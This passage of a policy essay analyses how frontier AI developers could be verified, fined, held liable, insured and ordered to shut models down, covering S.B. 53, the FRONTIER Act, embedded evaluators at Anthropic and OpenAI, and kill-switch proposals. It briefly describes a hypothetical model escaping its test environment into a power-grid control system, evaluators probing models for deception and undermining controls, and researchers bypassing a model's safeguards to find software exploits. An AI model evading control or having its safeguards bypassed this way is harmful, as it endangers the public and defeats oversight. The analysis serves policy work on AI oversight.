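If Northfield could not meet the first version of its framework in time for a launch, it could also amend the framework, release the model and publish the new text with a justification up to 30 days later. Journalists and competitors would notice, and the embarrassment might deter the company. But the amendment would be legal, so the deterrent would be the same one that applied to voluntary commitments.

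The European duties are formally stronger. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, whatever their frameworks say, so the AI Office can in principle tell a company that its safeguards are inadequate. But the Code lets providers write their own criteria for accepting a risk, so the Office would have to show that a company's criteria were unreasonable, and it has no legal limit to compare them with.

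Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects to leaving such decisions with the industry. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026), he wants AI companies to make decisions in the public interest. A law that enforces whatever a company chooses to promise can do little to ensure that, especially when caution would reduce the company's sales.

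The California Report defended this approach, calling it "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that frontier companies have much of the relevant expertise and that the evidence dilemma makes it risky to set standards early. They conclude that the state should let companies design their own risk management, make them disclose the evidence behind it, and give public bodies the means to verify their claims. That evidence can later inform stricter rules.

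This is a serious argument, and the difficulty of setting numerical limits supports it. If companies can try different methods but must publish the results, regulators can compare them. This approach also made a law possible in a state where the governor had just vetoed a stronger one.

S.B. 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The California Report recommended third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection, according to CSIS. The legislature dropped the requirement for third-party evaluation and narrowed the whistleblower protection. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write, and the act gives it no express power to inspect a developer or see the tests behind a summary. Illinois's law is the first in the United States to require outside checks, starting in January 2028. If METR's trend continues, models will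 by then manage tasks about 12 times as long as they do now.

The people defending the approach also have some interest in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie study, now works at Anthropic. Another of the study's writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Because this expertise is scarce and people move between employers, these ties don't justify dismissing their argument, but they are a reason to judge the law by what its text allows officials to verify.

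Ziosi and colleagues think S.B. 53 "will not, and should not" be the last word, and they do not claim that disclosure is enough. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. On 18 November 2026, eight days after their study appeared, the Governor of California announced the state's next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If California adopts such standards, companies will no longer decide alone what to promise in their frameworks.

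## How would compliance be checked and enforced?

A law that holds companies to their own safety frameworks works only if outsiders can tell when a company breaks its framework. A developer knows the results of all its internal tests and what its agents have been doing on its computers, but a regulator knows mostly what the developer reports, and even an accurate report can be misleading. Suppose Northfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, has a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, and each of five versions of a test has a 70% chance of revealing this. If the results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one version misses the ability. Northfield could run all five, accurately report a result that missed it, and leave out the rest.

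Requiring developers to publish everything would be a poor way to check compliance. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company proposes instead that outside evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators, so it matters who chooses them, who pays them and what they can see.

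The timing of outside testing also matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers from internal use and from a company's own procedures, such as monitoring that does not cover every deployment. Tests just before release could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

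### Who checks, and who pays

There are five main ways to get information out of a developer.

| Method | Who pays | Who picks the examiner | Access | How it can be captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Developer | Nobody | Whatever the developer reports | The developer leaves out bad news |
| Hired auditor | Developer | Developer | Set by contract or statute | The auditor wants to be hired again |
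| Government-licensed verifier | Usually the developer | Developer, from a licensed list | A legal right to records, staff and systems | Verifiers compete to be lenient |
| Resident examiner, as in banking | Usually the industry, through compulsory fees | Government | Continuous and on site, backed by law | Examiners adopt the company's outlook or hope to work there |
| State testing institute | Taxpayers | Government | Whatever the law or an agreement allows | Political pressure, or dependence on the developer's goodwill |

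How auditors are paid matters a great deal, judging by an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new one, they reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. AI is harder to audit than emissions because two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, which gives an auditor more room to favour a client without lying.

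Resident examiners avoid this problem because the company does not choose them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, stations examiners inside the largest ones and funds itself mainly from fees on the banks. But supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

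Staff at a state institute can use classified knowledge about weapons to judge what a model reveals, which private firms would struggle to do. But the institute has to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers, who pay much better.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed in September as pending before a House committee, would combine two of these methods. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The very largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation, an outside body licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, this second check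 works as follows:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the licensing rules within 180 days. Applicants submit their methods and staff qualifications, and must show that they are independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If the developer limits this access in any important way, the verifier has to describe the limits in its report.
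3. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any weakness, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The Under Secretary can review redactions that seem too broad.

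A verifier that concludes a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, argues that private specialists have the expertise and capacity to assess models, and approves of having the Commerce Department set the licensing criteria and step in only when the danger is imminent. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods faster than a legislature could rewrite a fixed test. It also stresses that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate.

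The scheme's main weakness is that developers choose their verifiers. Only a handful of companies would have to buy these assessments, so losing one client could ruin a verifier. Revocation is supposed to deter leniency, but a lenient verifier might not be found out for years. If it had five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, it would have a 95% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe and a 60% chance of getting through a decade.

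The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to see whether another team reaches the same findings. This power is a better safeguard because it does not depend on a disaster. Rep. Trahan's office also points to an annual Government Accountability Office report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. Having the Under Secretary assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers, as in Gujarat, would be better still.

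The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, because a single mistake could bankrupt them. But the fear of being sued helps keep other auditors careful.

The text also does surprisingly little to make developers fix weaknesses. A developer could be fined for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access or failing to answer its report, but the text sets no express fine for leaving a weakness uncorrected. The Under Secretary could write rules requiring correction in some circumstances. Without such rules, if a verifier found a company's safeguards inadequate, the company could publish the finding and continue as before unless the danger was imminent.

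### California builds the register first

California has created a licensing system but does not require developers to use it. Governor Newsom signed S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, A.B. 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency. Under S.B. 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier must be free of control by the company it assesses and may accept market-rate payment from that company, but not payment that depends on the result.

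An earlier version of the bill included a legal presumption that could have protected the developer of a certified model in a lawsuit, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By January 2026 the bill included a new state commission to oversee the scheme, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which names Fathom as the bill's source. The final law has neither provision, and it treats an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant in court but not conclusive. Treating audits this way is an improvement, because the presumption would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient verifier.

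Developers also have little reason to hire a verifier. The designation could reassure customers, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, but S.B. 813 will matter much more if California makes verification compulsory. Newsom moved in that direction nine days after signing the bill. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* moved the agency's deadline for publishing its criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also asked officials to advise him by 16 November on whether large developers should have to host verifiers in their laboratories and have their risk assessments independently verified.

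### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have started a voluntary version of the resident examiner. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators at Anthropic "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

Six people from METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, started work at Anthropic in October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

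In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to take the conclusions partly on trust, but they know how much evidence is missing. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled whether the conclusions were right.

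In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. By METR's own account, some of its people also have strong social ties to such employees, and Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. These ties do not seem to have led METR to offer only reassurance, since its report worried people in the field about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors. The harder objection to answer is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

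Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it makes money helping businesses deploy AI. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

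OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

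The assessors also face limits on what they may publish:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one.

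Apollo's terms appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The limit on Transluce seems to me the most damaging, because the public knows least about internal models. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but under the agreement they do not go to any government.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen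 the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily.

### What happens to employees who talk

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, so how a company treats employees who speak up matters. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced its assessors, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

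OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

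Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an employee who raises a reasonable concern can still break a fair rule in doing so. But people who remained at OpenAI could easily conclude that talking to an evaluator was dangerous, whatever the company intended.

S.B. 53 protects certain safety staff who report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right person inside the company, but not those who report it only to an outside evaluator. The FRONTIER Act's July text has no whistleblower protection, although it would give verifiers a right of access to staff. Congress could close this gap by protecting anyone who gives a licensed verifier information relevant to its assessment. Confidentiality rules would already bind the verifier, so the company's secrets would be much safer than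 if the employee went to a newspaper.

### How much a fine would hurt

Once an authority learns of a violation, it needs a penalty large enough for the company to notice. The table shows how long two companies would take to bring in enough revenue to cover the maximum fines. One has revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. The other, Northfield, has revenue of $600 million a year, or about $1.6 million a day.

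| Rules | Maximum fine | $50 billion company | Northfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes | 15 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 32 minutes (later violation) | 1.8 days (later violation) |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | 5 hours (30-day violation) | 18 days (30-day violation) |
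| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | 11 days |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation would cost the larger company $1 million a day, or about 0.7% of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted. At that rate, the fine would take more than four years to reach the EU's maximum of $1.5 billion. Separate violations add up, however, and ten of them continuing for a year could cost $3.65 billion. For Northfield, the daily fine for a single violation would take 61% of revenue. A fixed fine is therefore harder on the smaller company, whereas a percentage takes the same share of revenue from both.

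Whether a fine deters a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the larger company could launch a model 30 days early by denying its verifier access, and would earn an extra $600 million. The American fine for those 30 days would be $30 million, so breaking the rule would be profitable even if the company was certain to be caught. The European maximum would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was above 40%. Concern for its reputation, which these sums leave out, may also deter the company. The US attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that ignored it would be defying a judge rather than just incurring a fine.

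### Making developers pay for harm

Liability is more attractive than fines largely because the regulator does not have to know how the model works. The developer knows best where the dangers are, and if it expects to pay for the harm they cause, it has a reason to act on that knowledge.

Under negligence, the usual standard for accidents in American law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts have very little experience judging what counts as reasonable care in training a frontier model, and would probably look at what other developers do. Strict liability avoids this question by making the developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, as American courts do with blasting. But a developer that pays for all the harm while other people get much of the benefit may hold back useful models.

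A legislature can also write a duty of care into a statute, as US senators considered doing in September. Such a statute can let an authority act against a careless developer before anyone is hurt, whereas people can ordinarily sue for damages only after they have been harmed. A court would still have to decide what care is reasonable.

All these forms of liability become weaker when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Steven Shavell, an economist and legal scholar, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Society would like a company to choose the level of care that minimises

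cost of care + probability of harm × harm

but a company under strict liability minimises

cost of care + probability of harm × the smaller of harm and assets

Suppose Northfield, a hypothetical AI developer, has assets of $2 billion, and its model could cause a disaster costing $50 billion. Northfield cannot lose more than it has, so it ignores the other $48 billion of harm.

| Safety measures | Cost of care | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to Northfield |
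|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $500 million | $20 million |
| Basic | $5 million | 0.5% | $255 million | $15 million |
| Strong | $50 million | 0.1% | $100 million | $52 million |
| Extreme | $200 million | 0.05% | $225 million | $201 million |

Strong measures are best for society, but basic ones are cheapest for Northfield, which would choose strong measures only if it had more than about $11 billion to lose. A negligence rule would work slightly better. If courts treated strong measures as reasonable care, Northfield could avoid all liability by taking them, and would do so if it had more than $9 billion in assets. With $2 billion, it would still choose basic measures and risk liability.

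The richest developers could in principle pay $50 billion. But much of their value rests on expected future sales, which a disaster could wipe out just as the claims arrived. The damage from a large enough disaster would also exceed any company's assets.

### Insurance and proof

Compulsory insurance is the standard answer to Shavell's problem. If Northfield had to carry $50 billion of cover, and the insurer charged the expected loss, the premium would be $250 million with basic measures and $50 million with strong ones. Including the cost of the measures, Northfield would pay $255 million with basic measures and $100 million with strong ones, so it would choose the strong ones. But this works only if the insurer can see which measures Northfield has taken. If it can't, the premium will be the same either way, and Northfield will choose the basic measures to save the $45 million. The insurer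 has the same information problem as the regulator and needs the same kind of verifier, although it has its own money at stake in choosing a good one.

An insurer would also struggle to set the price, because it has no past claims to learn from. Suppose there have been 30 model-years of use without a catastrophe. At 95% confidence, that is consistent with a true rate between zero and about 10% a year, so the fair annual premium for $50 billion of cover could be up to $5 billion. Insurers usually cope with uncertainty by covering many separate risks, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

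The insurance system for American nuclear power is a partial model. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute to a common pool. Together, the insurance and the pool provide roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another. But the nuclear law also caps the industry's liability at about that amount, so Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage above the cap.

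Even a fully insured developer pays only if a victim can prove that its model caused the harm. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time without a model's help and 3% of the time with it. A third of the successful attacks that used the model would then have failed without it. But in an ordinary civil case, a victim must show that the model more likely than not made the difference, and a one-in-three chance falls short of that. On those statistics alone, every victim would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the deaths its model had caused. A court might also decide that the attacker's deliberate crime relieved the developer of responsibility.

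A legislature could instead make the developer pay a third of the damages in every case. It could also require developers to keep records of how people use their models and to let victims see the relevant ones, since the developer usually holds the best evidence. The developer would have no such records if the attacker had downloaded the model's weights and run them on their own hardware.

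## Should a government be able to block or shut down a model?

The threat of fines and lawsuits may make a developer more careful, but a government needs the power to block a release or order a shutdown to stop a model that is about to cause serious harm. A government with that power could also take a useful model away from millions of people by mistake, or a president could use the power to punish a company he dislikes.

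### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | Training | Internal use | Release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Developer may share early versions | Developer may share the model | Developer decides, whatever the tests find | No effect |
| Pre-deployment approval | Usually no effect | No effect, unless the law counts internal use as deployment | Developer waits for permission | Authority may withdraw permission |
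| Emergency suspension | Government can halt a training run | Government can stop staff from using the model | Government can block it | Developer must restrict or withdraw the model |
| Cap on a kind of development | Limits how the developer may build the model | Limits the use of AI to build its successor | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| Prohibition | Developer may not train the model | None allowed | None allowed | Developer must withdraw the model |

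The ranking is rough. A suspension hurts the suspended company more than a licensing rule does, but most companies would never be suspended, while every covered developer would have to apply for a licence. Federal testing in the United States is still at the voluntary end of the ranking.

### Permission before release

Under pre-deployment approval, a developer submits its evidence and waits for a decision, and the authority can refuse if the evidence is inconclusive. This goes further than the mandatory testing that 21 countries called for in September, because a company can get bad results on a mandatory test and still release the model.

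How well approval works depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose an authority reviews 30 models a year, one of which is truly dangerous. Its tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. On average it would block 0.8 dangerous models and 2.9 safe ones a year, so almost four in five of the models it blocked would be safe. If blocking a safe model cost society $1 billion, the scheme would pay for itself only if the dangerous model would have caused more than about $3.6 billion of harm. No harm AI has caused so far comes close to that threshold, although a pandemic would far exceed it.

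The other drawback is delay. Because the leading companies are so close together, a 90-day review could use up most of a company's lead. If every competitor had to wait equally long, the order of release would change little, but customers would get each model three months later.

Approval at release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A legislature could require permission before internal use, or even before training, but then officials would be judging a model that nobody had finished testing or that did not yet exist.

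Regulators can also approve an unsafe product. American officials certified the Boeing 737 MAX, then grounded it in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. An approval system for AI models therefore also needs an emergency power to shut a model down, and a legislature may decide to start with that power alone.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

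The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and meet the usual threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill sets no minimum probability. Read literally, it also covers a present risk of later harm, so a model that might help someone build a weapon next year arguably qualifies today. A court might insist on a narrower reading, but the Secretary would have broad discretion.

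The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, which lasts at most 45 days. To act for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.

Suppose Northfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, which has revenue of $600 million a year, is testing an unreleased model. The model escapes its test environment and gets into the control system of a regional power grid. Nobody is hurt. Northfield shuts down the copies it knows about but cannot be sure it has found them all. Its main product runs on a smaller model, which it made by compressing the unreleased model's weights.

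| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −3 | Northfield discovers the escape. |
| −2 | It tells a law enforcement agency, because a blackout could kill people and the bill allows only 24 hours. |
| 0 | It reports to the Commerce Department, just within the 72-hour limit. The Secretary decides there is no time for advance warning and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy of the order and the reasons for it by now. |
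| 5 | Northfield applies for a hearing, five days before the deadline. It can see the information on which the Secretary relied. |
| 35 | This is the last day for a decision. The Secretary upholds the order. |
| 41 | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional one would have lapsed. |
| 42 | Northfield sues in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force. |
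| 52 | The court must have set a timetable by now. |
| 60 | Northfield has rebuilt its test environment and asks the Secretary to lift the order. |
| 74 | The Secretary must have answered. |
| 131 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it. |

An order covers modified versions of the model unless the Secretary exempts them, so Northfield's product would go offline on day 0 although the company had done nothing wrong. By day 41, Northfield would have lost about $67 million in revenue, and no court could yet have considered whether the facts justified the order.

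At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this standard, and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. The court that reviews the final order can set it aside if it is "arbitrary" or unlawful, which is much harder for Northfield to show than that the Secretary was probably mistaken. Northfield's one strong protection is that the provisional order expires if the Secretary misses the deadline for a decision, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

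Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. That is about six times Northfield's daily revenue, but only 7% of the daily revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. A wilful violation also carries up to ten years in prison, which would probably worry the executives of the larger company more than the fine.

### Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government has already taken a frontier model offline without any such law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order covering two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers the next day, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald.

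The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). By Anthropic's account, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to get the model to find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models.

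The episode is evidence that existing powers can work fast, but they were a poor fit. The concern was apparently that anyone could get past the safeguards, yet the order was about users' nationality. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the government at the time, having sued the Pentagon in March for labelling it a national security threat. That does not show that the June order was retaliation, but people might understandably suspect it.

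The FRONTIER Act would have improved on this in some ways by requiring the Secretary to state the basis for the order, notify Congress within three days and set out what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. But the models were offline for 17 days at most, and a provisional order could have begun and ended in that time without a court examining the evidence.

The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could not use export controls for that purpose, but might still be able to use them by giving a different reason, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners.

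### A switch, a judge or a state official

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm from one of three causes |
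| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency that the company refuses to contain |
| Sanders's bill | Congress, in advance | None needed, because the ban is permanent |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their "kill switch" bill on 23 July, days after news of the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers of the most powerful models to have a working way to shut them down. According to Roll Call, developers could be fined up to $2 million a day for not having one and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

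The technical requirement is the bill's best idea, because an order to shut down a model is useless if the company has lost track of where the model is running. The FRONTIER Act does not list a shutdown mechanism among the topics for a safety framework. Another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models to that act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Good containment would prevent some of these emergencies.

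Under Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before a model could be blocked, and no other agency could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the same threshold of harm, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Safety campaigners criticized Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that it makes a model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act does, and lets evaluators certify themselves (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

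In June, Anthropic seemed to want governments to have broader blocking powers than its draft bill would provide. Its Advanced AI Framework proposed letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework also listed AI-accelerated AI development among four categories of catastrophic risk (Quartz, 2026). The draft bill's three causes leave out that category, and "imminent" is a stricter condition than "significant". Even so, an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

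There is a reasonable case for going to a judge first, because a judge does not answer to the president and American courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours if the government has its evidence ready. Getting that evidence is harder. The draft gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that this period starts when they complete their assessment, not when the danger first appears. A judge also has no technical staff to help decide whether a model could take down a power grid.

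In *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report published on 18 November, California proposed setting baseline safety standards itself, instead of leaving them to companies, and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California, companies would also need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

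This is a big change for the state. The expert report of June 2025 avoided the shutdown requirement in the vetoed S.B. 1047, according to a summary on Slashdot. The new recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

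### Capping AI that builds AI

California's report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input. A shutdown order works only if somebody notices the danger in time. If AI improved itself fast enough, officials and even the developer's staff might not notice, so supporters of a cap want to limit how fast it can improve.

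The government would have to decide what to measure. It could limit the computing power that AI agents may use for unsupervised research, or make a company wait before using a new model to develop the next one, as in the rule Lifland modelled.

It could also require a person to approve every new experiment, but a company could easily comply without meaningful review. If Northfield's agents proposed 200 experiments a day, one employee working eight hours would have less than two and a half minutes for each and would understand very little of what they approved.

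This research happens inside the company, so the state could enforce a cap on how much of it AI does unsupervised only if inspectors or evaluators could see internal records. A cap would also slow useful work, because the same AI agents can look for flaws in a model's safeguards. A sensible first step would be to make companies report how much of their research AI does unsupervised, since officials need to know the current level to set a reasonable limit. California's report also recommends such reporting in general terms.

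### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders would go furthest. The bill he introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would also temporarily pause advanced AI development and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

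The argument for a ban is that if a superintelligent system could permanently escape human control, a government would have only one chance to stop it, and an emergency order would come after the system existed. Someone who thinks such an escape is likely would find every other proposal here too weak.

A ban has to take effect before training, however, when nobody can measure the model's abilities, so a developer might cross the line without knowing it. Officials would have to forbid something they can measure, such as training runs above a certain size, and would then also forbid many models that are not superintelligent. The breadth of the temporary pause makes the ban easier to enforce but also makes it expensive. The ban would also bind only companies within reach of American law.

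### Vague triggers and political misuse

Critics of all these powers complain that the conditions for using them are vague. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) find it unclear who would order a shutdown, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The FRONTIER Act answers the first two questions well enough, but it doesn't adequately explain when a shutdown would be justified.

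Some vagueness is unavoidable. American mine inspectors can order miners out of a mine in "imminent danger" without a statutory list of every way a mine can collapse. But inspectors can draw on a long record of accidents, and the Secretary of Commerce would have no such record for AI. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk. The bill does not require publication, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any methods. Congress could correct that by making publication compulsory.

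Political misuse is harder to guard against. The president can fire a Secretary at any time, and 45 days without review is long enough to ruin a product launch or a stock market listing. The hearing offers limited protection because the Secretary makes the final decision. Requiring a judge's approval first solves this problem but risks delay when hours matter. The best arrangement is probably to let the Secretary act at once and require a judge's confirmation within two weeks, the normal limit in federal courts for a restraining order issued without notice.

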